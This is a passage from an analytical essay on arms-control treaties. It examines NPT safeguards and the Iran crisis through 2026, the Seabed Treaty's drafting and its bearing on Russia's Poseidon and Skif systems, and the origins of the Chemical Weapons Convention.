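| X | All members | Each may leave on three months' notice; after 25 years the members decide how long the treaty will continue |

The treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. No country that first tested a weapon after 1 January 1967 can be added, so a country such as India or Pakistan could join only by giving up its weapons.

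The treaty's duties differ greatly in precision. Article II bans non-nuclear states from acquiring nuclear weapons, and Article III requires inspections to check that they comply. Article VI requires the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament, but sets no deadline and provides for no inspections. The non-nuclear states had one source of leverage, which was that the treaty's initial term was only 25 years. They gave that up in 1995, when the members extended the treaty indefinitely.

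Article IV creates a different problem because nuclear technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. A centrifuge plant that enriches uranium to 4 or 5 percent for a power station can, with changes to its operation, enrich it to the 90 percent that bomb designers prefer. Distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell a technology's military form from its civilian form, is therefore poor for the plant and much better for the material. As Asterisk points out, a state can run enrichment and reprocessing plants within the rules and stop just short of a weapon. About two dozen countries keep some of this capacity as a hedge.

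### How safeguards work

Safeguards depend on records of nuclear material. A member without nuclear weapons first makes an agreement with the IAEA that covers all its nuclear material in peaceful use. Four more steps follow.

1. The state declares how much nuclear material it has, where it is and in what form, and supplies the designs of its plants.
2. Each plant keeps accounts of what enters, what leaves and what remains, and the state reports these to the agency.
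3. Inspectors count and weigh items, take samples, and compare the results with the accounts. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved material between visits.
4. The agency then decides whether it can conclude that no declared material has gone missing. If it suspects a breach, the Director General reports to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 states.

The central quantity in the accounts is "material unaccounted for":

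*Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)*

Suppose a storage site begins the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30. The books should show 110 kilograms. If inspectors measure 109, one kilogram is unaccounted for. Measurements are never exact, so the difference might be a measurement error rather than theft.

The agency judges whether a discrepancy matters by comparing it with a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a first bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20 percent uranium-235). These amounts allow for waste in manufacture. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium, so a skilled designer can make a bomb with less than a significant quantity.

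The one kilogram missing from the store is well below the 8 kilograms that count as a significant quantity. But a large reprocessing plant might separate 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, and a measurement error of 1 percent would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Accounting alone could not detect the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium from such a plant, so the agency also needs seals, cameras and frequent visits.

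The agency sets deadlines for detection that roughly match the time a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. It aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel, and one year for natural or low-enriched uranium.

Before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. That uranium contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, which is 10.6 times the 25 kilograms the agency uses as its yardstick for one weapon. The agency therefore counts the stock as enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The detection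 deadline for this type of material is one month, but by November 2026 inspectors had not verified the stock for seventeen months.

A state can also cheat by building a secret plant and not declaring its material. Iraq did this in the 1980s, and the agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. States that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines, research on the fuel cycle and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors may visit places that hold no declared material, often on 24 hours' notice, and can wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. The protocol is voluntary and, according to Asterisk, is in force in about 140 states.

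The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can expose a country that breaks the treaty, but only other governments can punish it. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* describes screening, monitoring and verification as the real contribution of the treaty and the agency. The agency's board can report a breach to the UN Security Council, which needs nine votes and no veto to take binding action, as ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) explains.

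### Iraq, North Korea and Libya

Iraq joined the treaty early and used its membership to hide a large nuclear weapons programme. Some of the secret work took place at a site that inspectors regularly visited, but the rules of the time largely limited them to checking what Iraq had declared. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also began rushing to make a bomb from the uranium in its inspected research reactors, hoping to finish between visits. Defeat in the Gulf War ended the attempt, and UN teams with much stronger powers then found and dismantled the programme.

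North Korea told the agency in 1992 that it had separated plutonium once, producing only about 90 grams, but inspectors analysed samples of the waste and found signs that it had done so several times over several years. North Korea refused them access to two suspected waste sites and announced in 1993 that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect, and in 1994 accepted a deal with the United States to freeze its reactors. The deal collapsed, and in January 2003 North Korea withdrew under Article X, claiming that it owed only the one remaining day of notice. It tested its first bomb in 2006.

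Libya bought centrifuge equipment and a bomb design from the network of A. Q. Khan, the engineer behind Pakistan's enrichment programme. Inspectors missed Libya's programme, which it gave up in December 2003 after secret talks with Britain and the United States and the interception of a shipload of parts. Eight years later, rebels killed Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, after a NATO air campaign, and North Korean officials have cited Libya as a reason never to disarm.

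Defenders of the NPT can say that no country has built a nuclear weapon while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, a claim that appears in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The claim is true but narrow, because North Korea did much of the work as a member and left before testing, and war interrupted Iraq's program. The basic safeguards of 1970 were weak against a state willing to lie about what it had, although the later ones are considerably better.

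### Whether members would have stayed non-nuclear anyway

Nine states have nuclear weapons. The treaty recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it, and North Korea left. Nine is far fewer than President Kennedy feared, but the low number alone does not show that the treaty caused it.

McNamara's list of eight candidates shows why it is hard to tell whether the treaty restrained states. Four of them built the bomb, China and Israel before the treaty opened for signature, and India and South Africa while outside it. The other four, Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany, joined the treaty and have no nuclear weapons. This pattern would fit if membership restrained states, but also if states that wanted the bomb stayed out and the rest signed because they gave up nothing they wanted.

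The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate these explanations in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Of the thirteen earlier statistical studies they counted, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no clear relationship. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, their unit of analysis was the country-year, such as Brazil in 1980. They used a country's characteristics to estimate how likely it was to ratify the treaty. They then matched country-years inside the treaty with country-years outside it that were similar on this estimate and other measures, and ran a regression on the matched sample.

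Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated that the chance of a country pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members. They also found that membership made a state less likely to acquire the bomb.

Matching can account only for what researchers can observe. A government's desire for the bomb is the most important variable, and governments have strong reasons to hide it. Two countries with the same income, rivals and alliances might differ in this desire, which might explain both why one of them joined the treaty and why it never started a programme. Fuhrmann and Lupu accept that their model cannot capture preferences perfectly, but their sensitivity tests show that a hidden factor would have to be very strong to reverse the direction of the result.

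This reply is reasonable but does not settle the question, and CSIS suspects that there may never be enough historical data to settle it. The figure of 1.14 percent may be too low, because members have more reason than non-members to conceal a weapons programme. But comparing members with non-members understates the treaty's effect if it also discouraged states outside it, by making suppliers more careful or neighbours less frightening.

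Some members plainly wanted the bomb, and their cases help show the treaty's effect. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 while its president was seeking a bomb, and soon afterwards cancelled the purchase of a French reprocessing plant. Taiwan's government ratified in 1970 but ran a secret weapons programme, which it shut down in the 1970s, revived, and shut down again in 1988. Both cases are successes by the test of effect in the first section, but the decisive pressure came from the United States, on which both governments depended for their defence. The treaty gave Washington a rule to invoke and inspectors to send, but it is hard to believe that either would have been enough without the threat of losing American protection.

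### The treaty as superpower collusion

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, build a theory around this kind of pressure. They use a game-theoretic model to argue that two popular accounts of the NPT are each incomplete without the other. In one account, the treaty is a grand bargain in which states give up the bomb in return for technology and a promise of disarmament. In the other, it is a cartel in which the states that have the bomb prevent everyone else from getting it.

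Some states would not comply for the sake of the bargain alone, so others had to coerce them. Coercion was a burden on the state applying it, particularly when the target was an ally. If the United States pressured West Germany while the Soviet Union let its own allies acquire nuclear weapons, the United States would damage its alliance with no benefit. Each superpower would therefore act only if the other did too. Even together, they could not sustain coercion of dozens of countries at once, so the system also needed most states to comply willingly.

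Coe and Vaynman trace this collusion to the superpowers' earlier experience with their own allies. France had built a bomb and grown more independent of NATO, while China had quarrelled with the Soviet Union and built one as well. They support the theory with the negotiating record and data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. Unlike many earlier studies, they conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation.

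Historians have mostly received Coe and Vaynman's argument well, with reservations. Leopoldo Nuti, in a set of reviews introduced by Maddux (2017) in *Article Review Forum 68*, argues that they neglect the wider Cold War. In his view, Soviet anxiety about West Germany mattered more than the trouble with France and China, and the superpowers cooperated because each could now destroy the other and both wanted a stable Europe. He adds that when non-proliferation conflicted with Cold War rivalry, the rivalry usually took priority. Pakistan is the clearest example. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said of American objections to its nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being".

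In both versions, the treaty was weak as law. Asterisk compares the early NPT to a picket fence, "more signal than barrier", and credits much of its later success to measures outside the text. India's 1974 nuclear test alarmed exporting countries into agreeing on controls. The superpowers restrained their allies and offered them protection. Sanctions, and occasionally air strikes, made cheating riskier. Robichaud thinks a widespread belief that respectable countries do not seek the bomb may have mattered more than any of these. If so, the treaty helped create that norm by giving governments a public way to commit themselves.

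### Iran since 2025

Iran ratified the NPT in 1970. The Security Council imposed sanctions on it from 2006, after the IAEA reported that Iran had failed to cooperate with an investigation of undeclared activities. Russia and China allowed the sanctions resolutions to pass. A deal in 2015 suspended the sanctions and capped Iran's uranium enrichment at 3.67 percent. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran then began to exceed the limits in stages.

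On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because it had not explained traces of uranium at sites it had never declared. Israel started bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The agency described what followed in a November 2026 report, reproduced in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Its inspectors stopped work when the attacks began and left the country at the end of June. In July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The two sides agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran said on 20 November that it no longer considered the agreement valid.

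A second war began on 28 February 2026. American and Israeli forces struck the enrichment site at Natanz again, and projectiles landed near the power reactor at Bushehr at least three times, according to Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*.

Inspectors visited Bushehr in September 2026 but have not seen any of the bombed sites. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency is "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025 and inspectors have never entered. The agency cannot conclude that Iran has not diverted nuclear material, but it has not found that Iran has. Before the attacks, the agency reported the size of Iran's most sensitive stock to a tenth of a kilogram. It now believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site and does not know how much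 of the rest survived.

On 9 September 2026 the board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Russia and China voted against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action by the Council unlikely, since both countries have a veto. The contrast with 2006 fits well with Coe and Vaynman's theory that enforcement needs the great powers to act together, which they no longer do over Iran.

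Iran remains a member of the treaty. In September 130 members of its parliament called for withdrawal, and in November the head of the parliament's security committee said that parliament could quickly pass a withdrawal law if the leadership decided to leave. A foreign ministry spokesman replied that no such decision had been made and that Iran would meet its obligations while it was a member, according to Profile's *Парламент Ирана готов срочно оформить выход страны из Договора о нераспространении* (2026). Iran's refusal to admit inspectors is hard to reconcile with that promise. Its ambassador to the IAEA has said that safe access to the bombed sites is "materially impossible", and its president offers inspections only as part of a wider settlement. The IAEA maintains that no state may suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

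The lawmakers who want to leave the NPT argue that inspection brought Iran no security and served as "a tool for identifying and targeting" its assets, according to Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*. Their complaint deserves attention whatever one thinks of their government. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between openness and safety in their other work. No public proof shows that inspection data guided the bombs, and Israel has excellent intelligence of its own, but a government deciding how much to show inspectors will still remember the case. The NPT has no article forbidding attacks on inspected plants.

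### The 2026 review conference and the unequal bargain

The treaty's members meet about every five years to review it, and by custom they adopt a final document only if no member objects. In May 2026 they failed to adopt one for the third time in a row. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia blocked it in 2022 over its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

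Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, attribute the latest failure mainly to one sentence: "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on it. Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had removed a passage condemning the attacks on its facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had cut the text from thirteen pages to eight to seek agreement, and had dropped a paragraph on North Korea at Russia's apparent insistence. In the end he did not put the document to the members. A last attempt to agree on procedure alone also failed because Russia, China and Iran opposed it.

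The failure did not change any state's legal duties, as Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, stressed after the conference. But she also told the nuclear powers that they could not neglect their own side of the treaty and expect other states to keep theirs.

Her warning repeats the oldest criticism of the NPT, that it lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. Kimball (2026) writes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that none of the five can credibly claim to be complying with Article VI. At the 2026 conference, the five worked together to remove language committing them to begin disarmament negotiations. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, had expired that February, and China is expanding its forces. The Iranian lawmakers call the arrangement "structural discrimination", and many governments with no sympathy for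 Iran would agree.

One answer is that the inequality existed before the treaty and would be worse without it. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) severely criticises the nuclear powers but calls the record on proliferation impressive, because far fewer states have the bomb than analysts feared in the 1960s. A non-nuclear state also gains some assurance that its neighbours are not building a bomb, whether or not the nuclear powers disarm. Brazil and Argentina, for example, each benefit from the other's restraint. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean went further and joined a treaty that bans nuclear weapons from the region.

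This answer explains why so many states have stayed in an unfair treaty, but the five nuclear-weapon states are still bound by their disarmament obligation under Article VI. The answer is weakest for a country that has a nuclear-armed enemy outside the treaty and no powerful ally. Pakistan never joined. Iran is in a similar position, and its parliament already has withdrawal bills on file.

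## The Seabed Treaty (1971)

States gave up much less under the Seabed Treaty than under the NPT. It bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from the ocean floor, where, as far as the public record shows, no government has ever put any. Its parties seem to have complied perfectly, but there is very little sign that any of them was tempted to violate it.

### Arvid Pardo's speech

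On 1 November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, told a committee of the General Assembly that states would soon be able to occupy the ocean floor and would have good reason to do so. The UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967) records his figures. American offshore oil production had grown from about 25 million barrels in 1947 to 240 million in 1965. Manganese nodules, which are lumps of metal ore, covered about a fifth of the Pacific floor. By one estimate they held enough copper to last 6,000 years at the 1960 rate of consumption, while the known reserves on land would last 40 years.

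The law encouraged states to take whatever seabed they could reach. In 1945 President Truman had claimed the resources of the American continental shelf, the shallow seabed that extends from the coast, and the international community had accepted such claims. Pardo thought the old rules on occupying unclaimed land might apply beyond the shelf. Under those rules, a state needs less control to own a more remote territory. He recalled that European powers had occupied strips of African coast and then claimed the interior.

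Pardo was concerned about stability as well as sovereignty. Missile submarines were almost impossible to detect, so each superpower could be confident of striking back after a nuclear attack. Tracking devices on the seabed might remove that confidence. He also imagined missile defences on undersea mountain ranges and mobile nuclear missiles near the seabed. Any such installation would need protection from spying, so its owner would probably claim the sea around it, and the other powers would race to occupy sites of their own.

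He asked governments to consider international control of the seabed before it was too late. *The Common Heritage* (Pardo, 1975) later reprinted the speech under a heading that includes the phrase "Common Heritage of Mankind". Governments dealt with minerals and weapons separately. They took until 1982 to settle who owns the minerals, when the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind. They sent the question of weapons to the disarmament committee in Geneva, which the United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired.

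### Whether either superpower planned to put weapons there

In March 1969 Gerard Smith, in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Smith)*, sent the White House a study by several departments. The departments wrote that the United States had no present plans or programmes for nuclear weapons on the seabed, that the cost did not appear justified, and that there seemed to be "little incentive" for either superpower to put them there. The departments were more worried that less advanced states might lay a crude nuclear device on the seabed to blackmail a neighbour.

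The evidence about Soviet plans is weaker because it comes from American officials. *Memorandum From the Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for International Security* (Ware, 1969) forwarded a paper in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff said they believed the Soviets had "little or nothing" on the seabed to inspect.

The Joint Chiefs opposed a treaty even though they conceded that no current programme was at stake. They thought the United States might one day need to put missiles on the seabed to keep them safe from attack. The United States led in marine engineering and had easy access to two oceans. The Soviet Union had more than twice as much land on which to disperse its missiles and a harder route to deep water, so it would lose less from a ban. The Chiefs concluded that a treaty "would bear a potential for grave harm".

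### From rival drafts to a joint draft

According to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1969), the Soviet Union submitted its first draft on 18 March 1969 and the United States its own on 22 May. The Soviet draft banned all military use of the seabed beyond 12 miles from the coast. The American draft banned only weapons of mass destruction, but its ban started 3 miles from the coast.

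Each draft suited the government that wrote it. The Joint Chiefs noted that the United States had more military and commercial installations on the seabed than any other country, and the military ones included surveillance systems. The Soviet draft would have banned the military installations, and the Soviet Union would have given up very little. The Arms Control Association reports that the United States rejected full demilitarisation because submarine systems and other technologies were vital to its defence.

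The American preference for 3 miles came mainly from bargaining over territorial waters and had little to do with weapons. At the time, the United States recognised territorial waters only 3 miles wide. It was willing to accept 12, but in return it wanted guaranteed passage through the more than 100 straits that wider territorial waters would enclose. The Pentagon did not want to concede 12 miles in one negotiation before securing that passage in another.

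In April 1969, two officials on the National Security Council staff roughly predicted the bargain in a memo to Henry Kissinger, *Memorandum From Spurgeon Keeny and Morton Halperin of the National Security Council*. Keeny and Halperin told him that none of the Pentagon's objections was of overriding importance. They expected that if the United States first offered to ban only fixed weapons, it would end up also banning weapons that crawl along the seabed, in exchange for Soviet agreement to leave other military activities unrestricted.

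The superpowers submitted a joint draft on 7 October 1969. The resulting treaty has the narrow scope of the American proposal and the 12-mile limit of the Soviet one.

### Verification and the coastal states

The Soviet Union had resisted inspectors for years, but it proposed reciprocal inspection of seabed installations. The Pentagon opposed the proposal, although it had long demanded inspection in every arms control agreement. It reasoned that the hard part was finding a device hidden in the ocean, and that a right to inspect would not help with that. The Pentagon also expected such a right to put pressure on the United States to reveal what its own underwater equipment was for.

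American diplomats gave the other delegations a different argument. Following the instructions in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 75159 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva*, they argued that entering an installation at great depth was dangerous and expensive, and might require equipment built for that one installation. They proposed a simple clause that a later conference could revise. According to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 154165 From the Department of State*, Washington accepted the words "right to verify" only on the understanding that they meant observation without interference and gave nobody access to an installation.

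The joint draft let a party verify by its own means or with another party's help, and committed the parties to consult about doubts. Many other states found this inadequate. A coastal state has rights over the resources of its continental shelf, which can extend far beyond 12 miles. A foreign ship that claimed to be looking for bombs there might interfere with drilling or learn where the oil was. Small states also complained that they had no means of searching the ocean floor. FAS's *Seabed* adds that some states wanted a larger role for the United Nations and some doubted that the procedures would work at all.

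Canada submitted a paper on the verification article on 8 October, the day after the joint draft appeared. In the UN's own seabed committee, according to the United Nations, delegations also pressed for coastal states to take part in verification. The superpowers revised the draft that month and again in 1970. The final Article III, in the text that NTI publishes, has three provisions that meet these complaints:

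- Any coastal state in the region that belongs to the treaty may join the consultations about a suspicious object, and may take part in further checks, including inspection.
- Verification must respect the rights of coastal states to explore and exploit their continental shelves.
- A party may verify through international procedures within the United Nations, as well as by its own means or with another party's help.

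Some requests failed. Brazil had submitted a paper on settling disputes, but the treaty has no procedure for this beyond consultation and the Security Council. Some delegations disliked using a 1958 convention to define the 12-mile limit, because most countries had never joined that convention. Article IV was meant to reassure them. It provides that nothing in the treaty affects any state's claims to waters or seabed. Peru and El Salvador, which both claimed waters out to 200 miles, still weren't satisfied, and they cast the only two votes against the text when the General Assembly endorsed it in December 1970.

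### What the treaty prohibits

Article I bans nuclear weapons and any other weapons of mass destruction from the seabed and the ground beneath it. It also bans any structure, launching installation or other facility there "specifically designed for storing, testing or using such weapons".

The ban on launchers makes this rule stricter than the one on orbital weapons. According to the American study, banning launching equipment would avoid another dispute like the one over the Soviet fractional orbital missile. It would also make evasion harder, since the equipment itself would be evidence of a violation.

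The ban applies everywhere beyond 12 miles from the coast. Within 12 miles, only the coastal state may place nuclear weapons on the seabed. The treaty does not apply under the state's territorial waters, however, so a government could let an ally put weapons there, an option the Joint Chiefs had wanted to keep.

The treaty allows conventional weapons at any distance from shore, as well as the tracking devices that Pardo had warned about. It also doesn't cover missile submarines, by far the most important nuclear weapons in the sea, because they operate in the water. For borderline cases, the American study proposed counting a weapon only if its "principal mode of deployment or operation requires the use of the seabed". That wording is not in the treaty, but it is a fair guide to what the Americans thought they were giving up.

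Sweden wanted a promise of further talks on a wider ban. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram 1145 From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* shows that in April 1970 this promise was still a clause in the preamble. In the final text it became Article V, which obliges the parties to keep negotiating in good faith, but no wider ban has followed.

### How a complaint would proceed

Suppose a party's survey ship finds a large sealed cylinder on the seabed 200 miles from land. The treaty lets the party observe it, as long as it does not interfere. If reasonable doubts remain, the party must consult the state responsible for the cylinder. If that fails, it notifies all the other parties, and the parties concerned cooperate on whatever further checks "may be agreed", which can include inspection. The party that started the process then circulates a report. If a serious question still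 remains, any party may take the matter to the Security Council.

The owner can stall this process, because inspection needs its agreement, and if it is a permanent member it can veto any action by the Council. But the owner has to admit that the cylinder is its own. If enquiries among the parties don't identify an owner, the state that found the cylinder may inspect it without anyone's permission, as long as it invites the states of the region to take part.

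Finding the cylinder is the harder problem. According to an American intelligence estimate of August 1968, which the study summarised, the United States could probably detect missiles in the open ocean before a substantial number became operational. The chances were much lower in enclosed seas, and the chance of finding a nuclear mine that needed no outside signals was minimal. The analysts also expected a party that badly wanted seabed weapons to leave the treaty openly rather than cheat.

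### Membership and compliance

The treaty entered into force on 18 May 1972, and 94 states had joined it by 2014. The United States, Russia, Britain and China are parties, but France is not. China acceded in 1991, although American officials in 1969 had not expected it to sign any time soon.

The parties held a first review conference in 1977, as Article VII required, and two more in 1983 and 1989. According to FAS's *The Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, the Conference on Disarmament decided in 1992 that no more were needed. There appears to be no known violation, and no public record of any party taking a complaint through the Article III procedure. The record would look the same whether every party complied or nobody looked very hard for violations. The lack of interest in further conferences suggests that governments stopped thinking about the subject.

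### Poseidon and Skif

Two Russian systems have made the treaty's wording matter again. Poseidon, which President Putin presented in 2018, is an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo launched from a submarine and meant to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. Press reports describe Skif as a ballistic missile that a submarine leaves on the seabed, where it waits for a command to launch, but there is no public confirmation that Russia has deployed one.

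| System and situation | Does Article I prohibit it? |
|---|---|
| Poseidon aboard a submarine or travelling through the water | No |
| Poseidon in a storage or launch container on the seabed, beyond 12 miles | Yes |
| Poseidon resting on the bottom by itself, beyond 12 miles | Disputable |
| Skif with a nuclear warhead on the seabed, beyond 12 miles | Yes |
| An empty Skif launcher, beyond 12 miles | Yes, if it is specifically designed for nuclear weapons |
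| Skif with a nuclear warhead, within 12 miles of Russia's coast | No |
| Skif designed only for conventional warheads | No |

The disputable case depends on the meaning of "emplace". A torpedo that Russia deliberately parks on the seabed for months looks like a weapon emplaced there. Russia could reply that Poseidon is a vehicle that has stopped for a while and does not need the seabed to operate normally. Under the American test of 1969, Russia would have the stronger argument.

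Skif as described is almost exactly the weapon the drafters had in mind, but Russia could still legally deploy it in its own coastal waters. A long-range missile loses little by being launched from there, and Russian forces could guard it. The Joint Chiefs raised a similar concern in 1969, warning that Soviet readings of the law of the sea might open areas as wide as the Sea of Okhotsk to such weapons. If the launcher could take either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, Russia could also deny that it was specifically designed for the nuclear one.

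### Whether compliance with such a ban is a success

The Seabed Treaty has a better compliance record than the NPT, but there is almost no evidence that it changed what governments did. No government is on record as cancelling a seabed weapon because of it, and the American study gave cost as a sufficient reason not to build one.

Another objection is that an easy treaty can take the place of a difficult one. Smith told the White House in a letter, now in the State Department records, that the seabed was the only item on the Geneva agenda that appeared negotiable. The study listed as one benefit of a seabed treaty that it "could reduce pressures" for early agreement on harder matters, such as a complete ban on nuclear tests. It is hard to know whether a test ban was achievable in 1969, since the Soviets rejected on-site inspection. But some American officials plainly valued the seabed talks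 as a way to keep the committee busy.

The best case for the treaty rests on the fact that governments change their minds about weapons. The Joint Chiefs used this point to argue against signing, but it also supports signing. If seabed missiles might become attractive one day, a promise not to deploy them has value, and it is easiest to get before any navy has launchers to defend. The study made the same argument about timing. It added that seabed weapons would be hard to command and monitor, so each side might exaggerate what the other had and overreact.

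On this view the treaty resembles insurance, and decades without needing it do not prove it worthless. But the treaty may fail when it is needed, because a party can withdraw on the same terms as under the NPT, and the intelligence analysts expected a determined party to do so. Such a government would still have to announce its intentions, which would give its rivals some warning and expose it to blame.

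The argument for acting early seems right. States gave up very little by accepting the ban, and without it a Russian missile on the floor of the open Atlantic would be legal. But perfect compliance so far is mainly evidence that nobody wanted the weapon. If Skif is real and works as the press describes, the treaty may for the first time restrict a government that wants to do what it forbids. Where Russia then put the missile, in its own coastal waters or in the open ocean, would be better evidence of the treaty's effect than anything since 1972.

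## The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993)

Armies owned tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons and had used them in several wars, whereas nobody is known to have put a nuclear weapon on the seabed. Since the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997, its members have destroyed all the stocks they declared at the outset and have let international inspectors into private chemical plants. Some members have cheated. Syria, for example, hid part of its arsenal and continued to gas its own citizens.

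### Earlier bans on gas

At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, Germany, France, Russia and other powers promised not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The American delegate, Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, refused. He argued that no such shell existed yet, so nobody could know whether it would be crueller than other weapons. He also argued that choking a ship's crew was no worse than drowning them with a torpedo.

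On 22 April 1915, German troops near the Belgian town of Ypres opened nearly 6,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. Germany could claim that it had not violated the ban on gas projectiles, because it released the gas from cylinders. Both sides later fired huge numbers of gas shells, which was much harder to reconcile with the ban. By the usual estimates, gas killed about 90,000 people in the war and injured roughly a million more.

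The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed the loophole by banning the use of poison gas in war, whatever the means of delivery. It did not stop anyone from making or storing gas. Many governments also reserved the right to reply in kind, which turned the protocol into a promise not to use gas first. Italy broke it in 1935 by using gas in Ethiopia, which had none to reply with. In the Second World War, Germany and Britain both held large stocks, and neither gassed the other's troops. This record fits Lamberth and Scharre's view that states comply mostly because they fear reprisal.

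### Iraq and the final negotiations

Iraq began using mustard gas, which blisters the skin and lungs, against Iranian troops in 1983. The next year it became the first state to use a nerve agent in battle. Both countries were parties to the Geneva Protocol. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed thousands of civilians. UN investigators confirmed that Iraq was using gas, but the Security Council imposed no sanctions, and several of its members did not want Iraq to lose the war.

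Iran still presents itself as a victim of chemical weapons that chose not to retaliate with them. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, told the convention's members in November 2026 that Iran could have responded in kind but never chose to make or use such weapons, according to Javan Online, an Iranian newspaper's website. He may well be right about use, but his claim about production is doubtful because Iran declared former production facilities after it joined the convention.

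Iraq had bought much of its equipment and raw material from Western companies. The Geneva Protocol did not restrict such sales. Because it banned only the use of chemical weapons, it also left Iraq's neighbours with good reason to build their own stocks.

Diplomats in Geneva had been discussing a complete ban for years, and inspection was the main obstacle. In 1984 US Vice President George Bush presented a draft that would let inspectors go almost anywhere at short notice. The Soviet government under Mikhail Gorbachev accepted the principle in 1987, though many people had assumed that Moscow would refuse. American officials then began to worry about the secrets at their own military sites, as they had over the seabed treaty.

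On 1 June 1990 Bush, by then president, and Gorbachev agreed to stop producing chemical weapons and to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each by 2002. The agreement never entered into force, but it committed the countries with the two largest arsenals to destroying most of them. The United States still wanted to keep a small reserve until every state capable of making chemical weapons had joined a ban, and to keep the right to retaliate. Bush gave up both demands in May 1991, shortly after the war against Iraq, in which American troops had carried gas masks. Negotiators finished the text in 1992, and 130 states signed it in Paris in January 1993.

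### Why governments gave the weapon up

Revulsion at gas was the oldest motive for the ban, and humanitarian arguments recur throughout its history. But they cannot explain the timing, because people had found gas disgusting since 1915 and governments had still stockpiled it for seventy years.

Gas had become less useful militarily, at least for the strongest armies. It drifts with the wind. Masks and protective suits reduce its effect, and they slow down the attacker as well as the defender. Nuclear weapons were a far better deterrent. Some of the old American munitions were leaking, and in 1985, eight years before the convention opened for signature, Congress ordered the army to destroy most of them. But the same law allowed new weapons that mixed two less toxic ingredients in flight, and production began in 1987. Gas also remained effective for Iraq, whose enemy had little protective equipment.

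So the great powers were giving up chemical weapons they could manage without, and in exchange they hoped to take them away from weaker states that valued them more. In the late 1980s, American officials suspected about twenty countries of having or seeking chemical weapons. At a conference in Paris in January 1989, Arab governments objected to giving up chemical weapons while Israel kept nuclear ones, and Egypt has stayed out of the convention for that reason.

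Fear of terrorism influenced the convention's ratification more than its text. In March 1995, two years after countries began signing the convention, the Japanese religious cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed thirteen people. The cult had bought the ingredients through front companies. Supporters cited the attack when the American Senate debated the convention in 1997, and the Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26.

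The mix of motives behind the convention looks much like the one behind the Outer Space Treaty, but chemical weapons already existed in large quantities, and thousands of private companies held the ingredients.

### A ban that depends on purpose

Article I forbids members "under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. The ban applies even if a government is retaliating against a chemical attack or using the weapons on its own citizens. Members must also destroy the weapons they have and the plants that made them.

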